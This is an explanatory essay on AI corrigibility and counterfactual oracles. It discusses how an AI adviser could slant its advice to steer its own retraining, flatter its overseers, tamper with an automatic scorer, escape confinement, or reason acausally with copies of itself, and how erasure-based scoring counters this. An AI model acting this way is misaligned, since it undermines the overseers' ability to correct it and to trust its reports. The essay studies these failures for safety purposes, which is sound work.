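# Safeguards that keep an AI from steering its own correction

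## How can an AI that accepts correction still steer it?

AI safety researchers call an AI system corrigible if it accepts corrections and does not work to prevent them. A correction changes the system's objective, training or permissions, or shuts it down. The people entitled to order one are the system's overseers, usually engineers and managers at the company that built it. Developers want corrigible systems because they expect to make mistakes. They may write down the wrong objective, or training may produce an objective that nobody wrote down, and someone must then be able to repair it. But as Carey and Everitt explain in *Human Control* (2023), an AI with a long-term objective will usually achieve more of it by continuing to pursue it, which gives the AI an incentive to keep the objective it has.

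Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, noted in *Corrigibility* (2017) that discussion of the problem has often centred on off switches. But an AI can leave every switch alone and still affect which correction its overseers order. The overseers have to find out what is wrong with the system and how to fix it, and when the system is capable they will be tempted to ask it. An AI steers its own correction when it influences their choice in ways they would reject if they saw them.

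Nate Soares and three colleagues considered this problem in 2015, when they wrote the informal definition of corrigibility that Carey and Everitt quote and build on. Under that definition, a corrigible AI tolerates and preferably assists attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers. It repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, including when it builds new systems. An AI could welcome every change, keep its off switch working and build no rogue copies, and still fail the definition by manipulating its programmers.

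### Eight retraining plans

Suppose a developer has a model that writes software, and the engineers discover that it has learned to make tests pass rather than to make the software work. Sometimes its code detects that a test is running and behaves well only then. The engineers draw up eight retraining plans, numbered 1 to 8, which differ in their data, their cost and how extensively they retrain the model. Seven would change the model's objective substantially, some for the better and some less so. Plan 5 would remove the particular tricks the engineers have caught but leave the model's aim of passing tests almost unchanged.

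Plan 5 looks promising because it takes few resources and eliminates the known tricks. The engineers cannot easily tell what any of the plans would do inside the model. The model has read the whole code base and all the training records, so they ask it which plan to use.

The adviser is the AI whose answers inform a choice of correction, and the target system is the AI that the correction would change. Here one model fills both roles. It will submit to Plan 2 as readily as to Plan 5, but it can still steer the choice. Using only true statements, it could describe the side effects of seven other plans at length and those of Plan 5 in one line, put Plan 5 first, or dwell on the deadline.

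### Two ways to arrive at a slanted answer

The model might slant its answer because it stands to gain. If it pursues high test scores over the long run, recommending Plan 5 is simply an effective way to serve that objective, because the plan lets it keep pursuing them. Such a model would probably favour Plan 5 whatever its overseers initially thought.

An AI might also have no stake in the outcome and still slant its answer out of habits it learned in training. Training assigns a number, called a reward, to a model's output and makes high-scoring kinds of output more common. For language models, that number often comes from people who compare or score answers, and they cannot check everything. An answer that agrees with them, sounds confident or omits the awkward part can score better than a more accurate one. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable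 Reward Functions*, argue that without special measures this kind of training may lead a model to win over its raters by any means available, including flattery and concealment. A model with those habits favours whatever the engineers will be glad to hear, which is Plan 5 if they are behind schedule and hoping that the cheap plan will do.

A self-interested adviser and a flattering one can give the same recommendation, but they need different fixes. Choosing an adviser with nothing to gain removes the self-interest, but a flattering adviser will go on flattering. A model may not even need to be rewarded for manipulation to learn it. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out that language models learn by imitating human text, some of which is manipulative, and can pick up the behaviour from it.

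### A test for the incentive

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) presents a test for when an AI gains from influencing somebody's judgement. The test needs only a causal influence diagram, which is a set of nodes joined by arrows. One node stands for the AI's decision, some for features of the world, and at least one for utility, the quantity that the AI's training maximises. An arrow means that one thing affects another.

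Their definition of a control incentive on a feature X starts with an AI that already acts optimally. The AI's decision stays the same, but X is given the value it would have had if the AI had made some other decision, d. If this swap changes the AI's expected utility, then its decisions affect utility through X. A control incentive on X exists when, for every optimal policy, the swap changes expected utility in some situation that can actually arise and for some alternative d. By the resulting theorem, a diagram allows a control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision, through X, to utility. A diagram allows the incentive if it exists for at least one way of filling in the numbers, so without such a path, no choice of numbers can create it.

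In the retraining case, the decision is the model's answer and X is the overseers' judgement about which plan is best. Two paths could run through it:

- answer → overseers' judgement → plan they choose → the model's objective after retraining → reward on later tasks
- answer → overseers' judgement → the score they give the answer

An obvious precaution is to make reward episodic, so that it depends only on the present question. The AI then can't gain reward on later tasks by influencing its overseers now, but it can still gain a higher score on the present question, because the overseers give that score after the answer has affected them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues make the same point about short horizons in general, using clickbait as their example. A recommender system that optimizes only one step ahead still has an incentive to serve clickbait, because the click comes immediately,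 while the user's disappointment comes too late to affect the system's reward.

Carey and colleagues use a recommender system as well, one that earns reward for clicks. The posts it selects affect the user's opinions, and the opinions affect what the user clicks, so the path exists and the system may profit from changing the user. A designer can hardly stop posts from affecting opinions. What the designer can change is the reward, by paying for the clicks that a model of the user's original opinions would predict. Then a changed opinion earns nothing. They attach a warning, which applies to every scheme of this type: the prediction must not itself contain the effect of changed opinions, and no other variable in the diagram may act as a stand-in for the one that the designer has disconnected. (Training methods that try to do this for overseers' judgements come later.)

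Carroll, Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the test has limits. An AI may fail to exploit an incentive because it lacks data or ability, and manipulation can also occur where no incentive exists. It is also hard to decide what counts as a separate node, since the line between a person's beliefs and preferences is not obvious. Still, the researchers expect training incentives to account for a significant share of the manipulation that systems learn in practice, and a designer can examine those incentives before the system interacts with anyone.

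### What a shutdown guarantee leaves open

Carey and Everitt apply the same kind of diagram to corrigibility. They imagine a chatbot trained to maximise the time a user spends talking to it. It might ignore a request to stop, for instance by opening a new window, or shape the conversation so that the user never asks. For the user to be in control, they write, the chatbot must follow instructions fully and must "not inappropriately influence the human's decision to disengage".

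Carey and Everitt then turn this into a definition with three conditions. The AI must be obedient, meaning that it shuts down with probability 1 if the human asks. It must ensure that the human is vigilant, meaning that the human asks for shutdown whenever letting the AI continue has lower expected value than stopping it, given the information available. And it must be cautious, meaning that shutting it down never leaves the human worse off, in expectation, than a neutral baseline of zero. Caution is meant to stop an AI from escaping shutdown by making itself indispensable. They prove that an AI meeting all three conditions yields non-negative expected value for the human.

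That guarantee rules out using threats, deception or withheld information to avoid shutdown. They concede that it can still allow other manipulation. For example, an AI might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant human would let it continue because it does more good than harm.

The choice among eight retraining plans is an example of this gap, because the model could satisfy all three conditions and still pick its own correction. Nobody is proposing to shut it down. The overseers are right to keep it, since it writes useful software and its slanted advice about Plan 5 does less harm than its work does good.

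### The basin of attraction

The risk goes beyond one bad retraining run, because a well-known argument for optimism assumes that correction works. In *Corrigibility*, Christiano claims that an approximately corrigible AI will help its overseers make it more corrigible. Even an AI that knows their preferences imperfectly knows that they want it to become less imperfect, so it helps them build successors that share their preferences more closely. A whole range of flawed designs would therefore move towards acceptable ones, and Christiano calls this range a broad "basin of attraction". Steering threatens the claim because this movement depends on what the overseers want, and an AI that advises them can change what they want. A commenter on Stuart Armstrong's *The limits of corrigibility* (2018) pointed out that if corrigibility means deference to the overseers as they are now, the AI can move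 the basin itself. Christiano agreed, and replied that he was aiming for an AI that influences people's values only in the ways they want.

A newer criticism concerns what overseers can notice. In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (December 2025), Jeremy Gillen treats the basin as another name for ordinary engineering by trial and repair. He compares it to building a cargo ship when one can test only on a lake. The builders quickly find and fix leaks and drag, but lake tests reveal little about whether the ship will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. He argues that AI training makes matters worse, because the easiest way to remove a bad behaviour is to train against the examples one has caught. This removes the behaviour, but it also removes the evidence that would show whether the cause is still there. Plan 5 is this kind of repair. Gillen also notes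 that when an AI and a human design the next version together, the AI has a strong incentive to allow or encourage certain human mistakes.

Gillen's conclusion that the iterative path is "near guaranteed to fail" is harder to assess. It rests on his rough count of the hidden flaws that could pass every available test, and he admits that searching for such flaws may inflate the count. One commenter asked why the AI couldn't run into a problem and flag it while it still wants to help. Gillen agreed that this could happen where the change is gradual, though most of the examples he could think of were abrupt. His narrower point about vanishing evidence does not depend on the count, and it matters most for choosing among retraining plans.

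### Informing or steering?

An adviser with no influence on the decision would be useless, so there has to be a line between informing overseers and steering them. People disagree about whether anyone can draw it.

Armstrong asks the reader to imagine the valet of an ageing billionaire who is deciding how to divide his money among his grandnephews and wants to look through the family albums first. There are far too many photographs to view, so the valet can decide the will by putting a few flattering ones on top. Showing a representative selection seems honest, but this is less clear if the billionaire says he cares only about kindness, yet also values flattery and would admit it after some gentle coaxing. The valet must then decide whether to coax him. Now suppose the billionaire would rather give to a good charity, but has only a vague idea of what makes one good and asks the valet to teach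 him. The valet can now shape the billionaire's values as well as his choice, since a dozen different lessons would all fit what the billionaire already believed.

Armstrong also doesn't think a list of forbidden methods helps. Such a list could easily include lies, threats and emotional abuse, but if an AI can bring anyone to any view in one pleasant hour of conversation, it can reach the same end without using anything on the list. The remaining option is to judge by outcomes, comparing where the person ended up with where they ought to have ended up, and that requires knowing what the person truly values. He says an AI that knew this would have little further use for corrigibility. He allows that weaker versions of corrigibility may be useful along the way, with AIs as advisers or tools.

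Christiano replies in the comments that it doesn't matter how pleasant the conversation is. If someone asked him whether he wanted his AI to choose its actions to make him value X without his knowing, he would say no. So he can ask the AI what it is trying to achieve. If it says it wants him to believe X, he tells it to stop, and it stops. If it lies, he can ask related questions and look for inconsistencies, and the AI has to tell increasingly elaborate lies to keep up the deception. In his view, the AI is either behaving corrigibly or deceiving him on a large scale, with no unclear cases in between.

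The same thread contains two good objections. Armstrong replies that true statements can mislead. If asked what it is doing, the valet could truthfully say that it is helping the billionaire write his will to the best of his abilities. Another commenter imagines an AI that is always honest and good at making arguments easy to follow, but that overrates certain kinds of moral argument. Its user could question it at length, find nothing wrong and come away convinced of something false. Christiano accepts that this can happen, but he treats it as a separate problem, less urgent than corrigibility, because people deliberating without AI also go wrong.

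His test does seem useful against a model whose aim is Plan 5, because the model must keep hiding that aim, and questioning might expose the effort. The test is much less useful against a model that has merely learned to please, since it has nothing to hide. If asked what it is trying to achieve, it can say that it is trying to be helpful, and nothing in its other answers will contradict this.

Standard methods assume that a person's preferences are fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues instead let preferences change over time, partly through the AI's own actions, and ask which preferences the AI should serve. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob hates them at first, so the first exposure scores −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each further exposure at +100. An AI that maximizes the total of Bob's reactions as they occur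 will convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead, and Bob will approve once converted.

An AI could serve the original Bob instead, but doing this for everyone would lock people into their initial views, including people who would have been right to change their minds. Carroll and his co-authors compare eight such answers and find that each either permits influence that people would object to or is too cautious to be practical. Their most careful proposal allows only policies that every version of the person would rate at least as highly as the AI doing nothing, and in many of their settings no other policy meets that standard.

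Suppose overseers choosing a retraining plan lean towards Plan 2 before reading an AI's advice and prefer Plan 5 afterwards. If they trust only their earlier judgement, they learn nothing from the advice, but if they trust only the later one, they are judging the advice by a preference it helped create. A workable standard is whether the overseers, before reading the advice, would have objected to how it changed their minds if they could have seen the whole process. This is close to what Carroll, Chan and colleagues call covertness, the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them, which they treat as one way to tell manipulation from persuasion. The standard is imperfect because nobody can show overseers the whole process when even the system's designers do not fully understand the system.

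The retraining case is also easier than the billionaire's charity, because Plan 5's effect on the model's objective is a matter of fact and the overseers already know they want the objective fixed. An adviser that leaves them believing Plan 5 fixes it has misled them, whichever theory of human values is right. Armstrong's difficulty applies only to marginal questions, such as how much delay a deeper repair is worth.

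### How far current systems can move people

This would matter little if people were hard to influence or models never tried to influence them. Evidence that models do try comes from deployed products. Carroll, Foote and colleagues cite documented sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear, and clickbait in recommender systems. They argue that both are expected results of training that rewards people's reactions. Their own work is theoretical and shows which behaviours such training rewards. The match with sycophancy suggests, but does not establish, that the reward caused it.

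*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered studies of persuasion, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants, not counting the persuaders. In the first study, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, typically for about 15 minutes, and rated it again. The strongest human group was 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They helped choose the topics, had three weeks' notice and were paid to prepare, with prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points further than a control chat about something non-political, and the AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Among participants who began opposed to the proposal, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up in favour, compared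 with 24 to 34 per cent across the human groups.

Forty-three debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but they still trailed it by 4.1 points. A further study measured behaviour through real donations to Save the Children, and the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers.

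Only a limit on output removed the AI's advantage. The debaters had averaged 54 words per reply and taken about 95 seconds over each, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −1.7 to +1.6. They conclude that the advantage comes from presenting more information faster. This is uncomfortable for overseers, who would also hope for long, fact-filled answers from a good adviser.

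The experiment is only loosely comparable to an AI persuading its overseers. The AI had instructions to persuade, so the results measure ability and don't show whether a model would try unprompted. The participants were members of the public discussing policy for a few minutes, whereas engineers choosing a retraining plan have expertise, colleagues, and time to check. Knowledge did help the participants somewhat. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more.

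## What happens if an AI's answers are scored only when nobody reads them?

Even with episodic reward, an adviser can gain by influencing the overseers who score its answer. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposed removing that gain by separating the answers people read from the answers that earn reward.

Armstrong and O'Rourke write about oracles, AI systems whose only action is to answer questions. They assume the worst case, in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and at least one possible answer would get its users to release it from confinement, bringing it the highest possible reward. An ordinary oracle would give that answer. Its designers could remove the motive by always switching it off before anyone reads its answer, but an oracle that never earns reward has no reason to be useful. They therefore keep the shutdown and add a rare exception in which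 the oracle can earn reward but nobody sees its answer.

### From question to reward

The procedure has five steps.

1. The users ask about some quantity F that they will be able to establish later, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The oracle gives its answer, o, without knowing whether anyone will read it.
3. A random draw decides what happens to the answer. With a small probability the draw produces an erasure event, written E.
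4. If E occurs, no person ever sees the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits for the true value of F, and pays the oracle according to how close it came.
5. If E does not occur, the oracle receives zero reward and the system shuts it down. Only then do the users read the answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke call this a counterfactual oracle, because its best strategy is to answer as if nobody will ever read the answer. Its reward is

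R = I_E · S(F, o)

where I_E equals 1 if the erasure event occurs and 0 otherwise, and S is a scoring rule, a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a score.

The scoring rule has to be proper. Writing 𝔼 for an expected value, S is proper if a forecaster maximises 𝔼[S(F, o)] by answering o = 𝔼(F), its honest expectation. The usual example is the squared error with a minus sign, −(F − o)². Suppose a share will be worth either 10 or 20, with equal probability. A forecast of 15 has an expected squared error of 25, while a forecast of 10 or 20 has an expected squared error of 50, so the honest average scores best. The plain distance between forecast and outcome would not work here, because every forecast from 10 to 20 misses by 5 on average. Armstrong and O'Rourke give a general recipe as well: any strictly convex, differentiable function g yields a proper rule

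S_g(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o)g′(o).

With g(o) = o², this equals F² − (F − o)², which ranks answers exactly as squared error does, as long as the answer doesn't affect F.

The erasure event secures that condition. With the squared-error rule, the oracle's expected reward is

P(E) · 𝔼[−(F − o)² | E] + P(not E) · 0.

The expected squared error after an erasure splits into two terms:

𝔼[(F − o)² | E] = Var(F | E) + (𝔼(F | E) − o)².

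Var(F | E) measures how unpredictable F is when nobody has read the answer, and 𝔼(F | E) is the average value of F in that case. An unread answer cannot change either. The oracle can therefore reduce only the last term, which it brings to zero by answering o = 𝔼(F | E). The probability of erasure multiplies the whole expression, so making erasures rarer does not change which answer is best. The oracle also no longer has an incentive to give an answer that would get it released, because that answer works only if someone reads it, and the oracle then scores zero.

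*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) represents the design as two copies of the world, one where people read the answer and one where nobody does. Only the answer in the unread copy has an arrow to the reward. Because no directed path runs from the answer through anybody's judgement to the reward, the diagram rules out an incentive for the AI to control that judgement.

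### Why a good scoring rule is not enough by itself

A proper scoring rule can fail to keep an oracle honest when people read its answers. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an oracle that predicts a company's stock will be worth nothing in a week. If enough people trust the oracle, the company quickly goes bankrupt and the oracle gets a full score. This is a self-confirming answer, one that becomes true because people read it and act on it.

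Scoring answers that people read can reward inaccurate forecasts as well as self-confirming ones. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that every strictly proper rule can reward a forecast that is inaccurate once announced, even where exactly one forecast would be accurate. Suppose that announcing a 50 per cent chance of an event leaves the chance at 50 per cent, while announcing 90 per cent moves it to 85. The accurate announcement has an expected squared error of 0.25, and the inaccurate one has an expected squared error of 0.13. The second forecast is off by five points, but it scores better because it makes the event much easier to predict. Erasure removes this incentive, because an unread answer can't make the event more predictable.

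### Twenty-six companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the design with a small simulation. They invented 26 companies and trained a neural network with a single hidden layer of 128 neurons to predict each one's profit. The network's only input was the company's identity. When an erasure occurred, company number i made a profit of 26 − i, so the profits ran from 25 down to 0. When the prediction became public, investors and customers reacted to it, and the company's profit was 0.7 times what it would have been under erasure, plus 0.6 times the prediction.

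The company would earn 6 if nobody read a forecast, so a perfect counterfactual oracle predicts 6. Publishing that forecast raises earnings to 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8, so the forecast is 1.8 too low. A self-confirming forecast p must satisfy p = 4.2 + 0.6p, which gives p = 10.5. An oracle scored on published forecasts could answer 10.5 and have zero error.

The network learned only from erased episodes, and Armstrong and O'Rourke plotted its error on unread and published predictions against the number of those episodes. The error on unread predictions fell to zero, but no amount of training could have done the same for published predictions, because the network was learning what a company's profit would be if investors never saw the prediction. Even a perfectly trained network misses each published profit by 30 per cent of the unread profit, which gives a mean squared error of about 19 if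 users ask about every company equally often.

The simulation confirms the derivation and gives a rough idea of the method's drawbacks. It provides little evidence about a capable model, because this network had only 26 parameters to learn and no way to work out what readers would do. The readers' reactions were also mild and happened to raise profits, so a self-confirming forecast of 10.5 would not have harmed the company, unlike a self-confirming forecast of bankruptcy.

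### Asking about the eight plans

The engineers with the flawed coding model can ask it, "Which plan would the overseers choose after three months of study, had they not read your answer?" An automatic system can score the reply because this question will have a definite answer, whereas no instrument measures whether a plan is best. If the draw erases the reply, the engineers study the plans for three months without it, and the system scores the reply against the plan they choose. Otherwise, they read the reply immediately and may save much of the three months.

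Squared error on the plan numbers would be a mistake. An oracle that thought Plans 2 and 8 equally likely would answer with their average and so name Plan 5. Armstrong and O'Rourke have a formula that avoids this. The oracle names the outcome x that it considers most likely and gives a probability o, and its reward is

R = I_E · S_g(I_{X=x}, o)

where I_{X=x} is 1 if the named outcome occurs and 0 if not, and g is increasing as well as convex. With g(o) = o², an oracle that names a plan whose true probability is p has an expected score of 2po − o² after an erasure. That is highest at o = p, where it equals p². So the oracle does best by naming the likeliest plan and stating its probability honestly. If the overseers would choose Plan 2 with probability 0.6 and Plan 5 with probability 0.1, then naming Plan 2 earns 0.36 on average and naming Plan 5 earns 0.01. Naming Plan 5 and claiming a probability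 of 0.6 for it earns −0.24.

If answers are scored only when nobody reads them, a self-interested adviser gains nothing by slanting them, as long as its reward is confined to the present question. The adviser could talk the engineers into Plan 5 only if they read its answer, and it earns nothing when they do. The method also helps with a flattering adviser. No engineer scores an answer after reading it, so training doesn't favour a pleasing tone or the omission of awkward facts. An engineer's hope that the cheap plan will do can't reach the adviser through a rating, but it can still affect the advice if it would survive three months of study, because the oracle forecasts whatever the engineers would conclude, including their mistakes.

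A plan number and a probability make for thin advice, and overseers would like reasons as well. In 2019 Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions to put to oracles, in a forum post titled *Contest*, and one of the entries suggests how to score free text. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, proposed that after an erasure a human should answer the same question without seeing the oracle's answer, and that an automatic system such as a language model should then measure the distance between the two texts. In his notation the oracle M receives the question Q and suffers the loss

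L = d(H(Q|M), M(Q))

where M(Q) is the oracle's answer, H(Q|M) is the human's, and d is the distance. The bar in H(Q|M) means that the human may consult the oracle on other questions, with the same erasure rule for each. Hubinger hoped that this would let the human answer harder questions than they could alone.

For the retraining decision, the overseers would finish an erased case by writing their own report on the eight plans, and the program would compare it with the oracle's. The oracle's best answer is then a report close to the ones they might write, including the arguments. Neither a persuasive falsehood nor an important truth improves the score unless the overseers would have written it themselves. If the comparison gives much weight to shared vocabulary, two reports can count as similar while recommending different plans, so it would be sensible to score the plan number separately.

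Wei Dai, another contributor, proposed a similar question to the one about the plans, asking the oracle what a committee of humans would recommend doing next. In his version, the system carries out the predicted recommendation directly, and the committee can recommend further queries, so a series of forecasts becomes an agent. Engineers who want to stay in charge of the correction would use the forecast without executing it automatically.

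### Random checks and imagined erasures

Christiano arrived at nearly the same mechanism while working on a different problem, the amount of human attention that oversight requires. In *Human in counterfactual loop* he describes an autonomous system that, each time it needs human feedback, flips a coin that comes up heads perhaps 0.001 per cent of the time. If the coin comes up heads, the system consults a human. On either result, it predicts what the human would say if the coin had come up heads, and acts on that prediction. Since the feedback may arrive long after the decision, the human can deliberate for hours over a choice the machine made in seconds. One person can also oversee many machines.

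*Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* gives the general version. Developers usually collect labelled examples, train a system on them and then deploy it. The deployed system may meet cases unlike its training data, or rely on coincidences in that data that no longer hold. Under counterfactual oversight, people label a random subset of the real cases, chosen only after the system has made its decisions. If the system can't predict the choice, it can't tell which cases will count for training, so good behaviour on the labelled cases is evidence about all the others. An erasure draw gives the same assurance if the oracle can't predict it. An oracle that knew which answers people would read could forecast honestly in the unread cases and do something else in the rest.

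In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019), Wei Dai pointed out that a counterfactual oracle is a form of online supervised learning in which training cases are chosen at random. An erasure means that the current case has become a training case. The label must come from people who have not seen the oracle's output, though they may see the question, and a simple automatic comparison of the output with the label produces the score. Everitt and colleagues note that ordinary supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples labelled in advance, already has this causal structure, because the system's outputs cannot affect labels that already exist. The random draw adds new cases while the oracle is in use, so it keeps up when the overseers or the models they correct change. Wei Dai also listed safety problems that this arrangement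 leaves open, including the possibility that training may produce a model with a goal other than the one it rewards.

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, keeps the erasure but has the system simulate it. His systems use two models of the world. The learning world represents the real surroundings, from which the system gathers observations, and the planning world is a deliberately altered copy in which it works out its best action. In an oracle's planning world, people always see a blank screen. The oracle finds the text that would best predict events in that world, then displays it in the real one. The overseers can read every answer and never have to make a decision without advice.

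The system must learn how people behave in front of a blank screen, even if its records contain no such cases. Holtman interprets Armstrong and O'Rourke's real erasures as exploration, the practice of occasionally trying an action to learn its effects. He suggests that the system could learn more easily from past occasions when people read an answer to an unrelated question. Engineers who have just read a forecast of server costs know as little about the eight plans as engineers with a blank screen. That seems a reasonable substitute, but it makes the safeguard depend on how well the system extrapolates. If every erasure is imagined, the overseers also have no sample of real cases in which to check the system's forecasts against what happened. Holtman's version also needs a separate planning model that the system's designers can alter, which an ordinary language model lacks.

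A related recent proposal does not use erasures. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training a predictor on a fixed body of data and never using the consequences of its deployed answers as a training signal. Developers may add consequences they later observe to the data for a future predictor, but only as ordinary observations. The predictor has no stake in the effects of its answers, yet, unlike a counterfactual oracle, it can forecast what will happen once people read a particular answer. Where several answers would each come true if announced, a separate program chooses among them by written criteria that people can audit. The proposal is a formal argument rather than a tested system. For one important step, sorting the training data into facts and mere claims, Bengio and colleagues state requirements but leave the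 algorithm to later work.

### What the overseers give up

An oracle that learns from erased cases can answer only questions that somebody will later be able to score. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is useful only if, after an erasure, someone tests the treatment and enters the result into the scoring system. The engineers most need to know whether Plan 5 leaves the model's objective unchanged, but they have no test that would settle it, so they have to use their own verdict after long study in place of the truth. Armstrong also notes in *Contest* that users of these oracles cannot ask whatever they like or hold long discussions to clarify terms.

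Scored cases are scarce, and each one requires people to make a decision without the oracle's advice. If a developer makes 50 such decisions a year and erases one answer in a hundred, the oracle gets a scored case about once every two years. Erasing one in ten gives five cases a year, but requires five unadvised decisions and five full studies. Armstrong and O'Rourke let the users ask several questions within one erasure and add up the scores, so a single three-month study could also reveal which plan came second, how many engineers dissented and which side effects they listed. Because these answers are closely related, they provide less information than the same number of separate decisions would. Past decisions also help, because the people who made them never saw an answer from this oracle.

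Christiano expects a sophisticated predictor to need very little direct observation of its overseers. If it hears someone say "Please be careful with those boxes", it can infer that they would object to a plan that involves dropping the boxes, without having seen any boxes dropped. This is plausible for everyday preferences, but less reassuring for retraining plans, where the overseers' conclusion depends on technical findings they haven't made yet.

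The oracle's forecast is also limited to what the overseers would work out for themselves. If three months of study would not reveal the fault in Plan 5 and the overseers would choose it, a perfect oracle predicts Plan 5, even if it could have pointed out the fault. This limit makes the design safe, because the overseers receive only a forecast of their own conclusion and nothing that the oracle invented to influence them. The forecast is most useful when time is short. Engineers behind schedule lean towards the cheap plan, and a forecast that they would choose Plan 2 after proper study gives them a strong reason to wait. Christiano proposes a test that would suit this use. It involves recording the circumstances of a decision, letting people deliberate on it at length, and checking whether the AI or a hurried human better predicted their conclusion.

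Armstrong suggests a partial way past the limit. In his example, a funder must choose among a million research projects. The funder commits to picking two teams at random if an erasure occurs, funding both for a year and comparing the results, and asks the oracle which team it expects to beat the others most consistently. The engineers could likewise commit to running two randomly chosen plans on copies of the model and comparing the copies six months later. The oracle would be forecasting results rather than opinions, so it could use knowledge that the engineers lack. But the comparison depends on the quality of their tests, and a plan that hid the flaw well could win because of the vanishing evidence that Gillen describes.

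Finally, once people have read the answer, the premise that nobody reads it is false, and if the outcome depends on what they believe, the answer describes the wrong situation. This is Heitzig's main objection to counterfactual questions in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026). Even if the oracle accounts for its readers, several different forecasts may each come true if announced, and an oracle free to choose among them would be deciding the outcome. He therefore proposes that the oracle report a range, selected by a rule that leaves it no choice. For the company whose profit would be 6 if nobody read the forecast, his rule for intervals would give a range from 6 to 10.5. This assumes that people never react to a range in a way they would not react to any single figure in it.

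His objection is serious for share prices and profits, where readers want to know what will actually happen. It matters less for the eight plans, because the engineers want to know what they would have concluded without the oracle's influence, and that is still worth knowing after they read the answer.

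## When does scoring unread answers fail to prevent steering?

Erasures stop an oracle from gaining by influence only while five conditions hold. The oracle must be unable to tamper with the automatic scorer, and it must care only about the present question. Nobody may repeat a question after an erasure, and no other oracle may publish an answer to it. Training must also give the oracle the aim that the reward describes, rather than another aim that leads to the same answers in training. Armstrong and O'Rourke state most of these conditions, but engineers under deadline pressure could break some without noticing.

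### Tampering with the scorer

In an erased case, a machine judges the answer instead of a person, and Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the oracle cannot manipulate this machine. Critics object that this moves the problem instead of solving it. A capable oracle might score as well by altering the record of the outcome or the scoring program as by forecasting accurately. The overseers have promised not to look at erased answers, so they may never notice.

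The flawed coding model is a bad candidate for this kind of trust. It has learned to make tests pass by whatever means work, and it may have written some of the software that would record the engineers' choice and compare it with the forecast.

The best reply is to record the correct answer before comparing it with the oracle's. After an erasure, the engineers finish their three-month study and record "Plan 2" while the oracle's answer is still sealed. A few lines of code then check whether the two plan numbers match. The oracle's answer cannot influence the record, because nobody who produced the record has seen that answer, and such a short program offers little to exploit.

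Scoring unread answers works less well when the answers are free text. In Hubinger's version, a language model scores the oracle's report on its similarity to the human report. The model has weaknesses, so some texts might score high without resembling the human report. Overseers can avoid this by scoring only the plan number and its probability, but then nothing rewards the oracle for giving good reasons.

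Sealing the answer also doesn't stop an oracle from breaking out of its computer. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume perfect containment, but critics point out that the oracle has to run for a while before anyone can shut it down. Some of them object more generally that the design relies on clever engineering to control a very capable system, and that one overlooked case could be enough for it to fail. The same is true of much AI safety work. Erasures at least remove one of the system's reasons to work against its overseers, which stronger containment would not do.

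### Caring about other questions

In the comments on *Oracle paper*, the forum post that announced the design, a reader imagines an oracle that answers every question with the same harmful message. Erasures are rare, so somebody soon reads the message and releases the oracle, which collects the maximum reward. The post's author replies that the episode ends before anyone reads the answer, so an oracle with episodic reward gains nothing from what readers do next. The reader asks whether this assumes a cooperative AI, and the author answers that designers choose the reward and can train the oracle episodically.

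Designers choose the reward, but training may still produce a system that pursues something else. *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, a forum post by Rubi and Johannes, mentored by Hubinger, describes two aims that would fit the same training data. An oracle that maximises its total accuracy over every question it will ever answer benefits from a rapid stream of easy questions, while one that minimises its total error benefits if people stop asking. Either might accept a worse score now to influence what people ask later.

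Whether scoring unread answers prevents steering depends heavily on the training method. One possible procedure leaves a model unchanged when it succeeds in an episode and randomises its parameters when it fails. After a long enough run, this should produce a model that succeeds in every later episode, possibly because its answers make those episodes easy. Gradient descent, the usual method, adjusts the parameters according to the present episode's score, which should push the model away from sacrificing that score for later ones. Rubi and Johannes think that training may well produce a model that cares only about the present question by default, but they know of no way to guarantee this or test for it.

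Even an oracle that aims only to score well on the present question might slant its answer, depending on how it reasons about copies of itself. A developer consults the same model repeatedly, so near-identical copies gave the earlier answers. If those copies slanted their advice towards cheap plans, the engineers may have got into the habit of choosing the cheapest, which would make today's choice easy to forecast. The present oracle cannot change what earlier copies wrote, but it may conclude that they reasoned as it does. It could then infer that if it slants its answer today, they probably slanted theirs, and today's choice is probably easy to forecast.

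Let c be the expected score that the oracle loses in an erased case by slanting its answer, and b the score it would gain if the earlier copies had slanted theirs. Let d be the amount by which its own slanting raises the probability that they did. An oracle that reasons this way slants whenever

d · b > c.

If c is 0.05 and b is 0.20, the oracle slants its answer once d exceeds 0.25, and d could be close to 1 for near-identical copies. Decision theorists call this reasoning acausal because the oracle's choice is evidence about the earlier answers but doesn't cause them. An oracle that reasons causally treats those answers as fixed, so it sets d to zero, finds only the loss c, and answers honestly.

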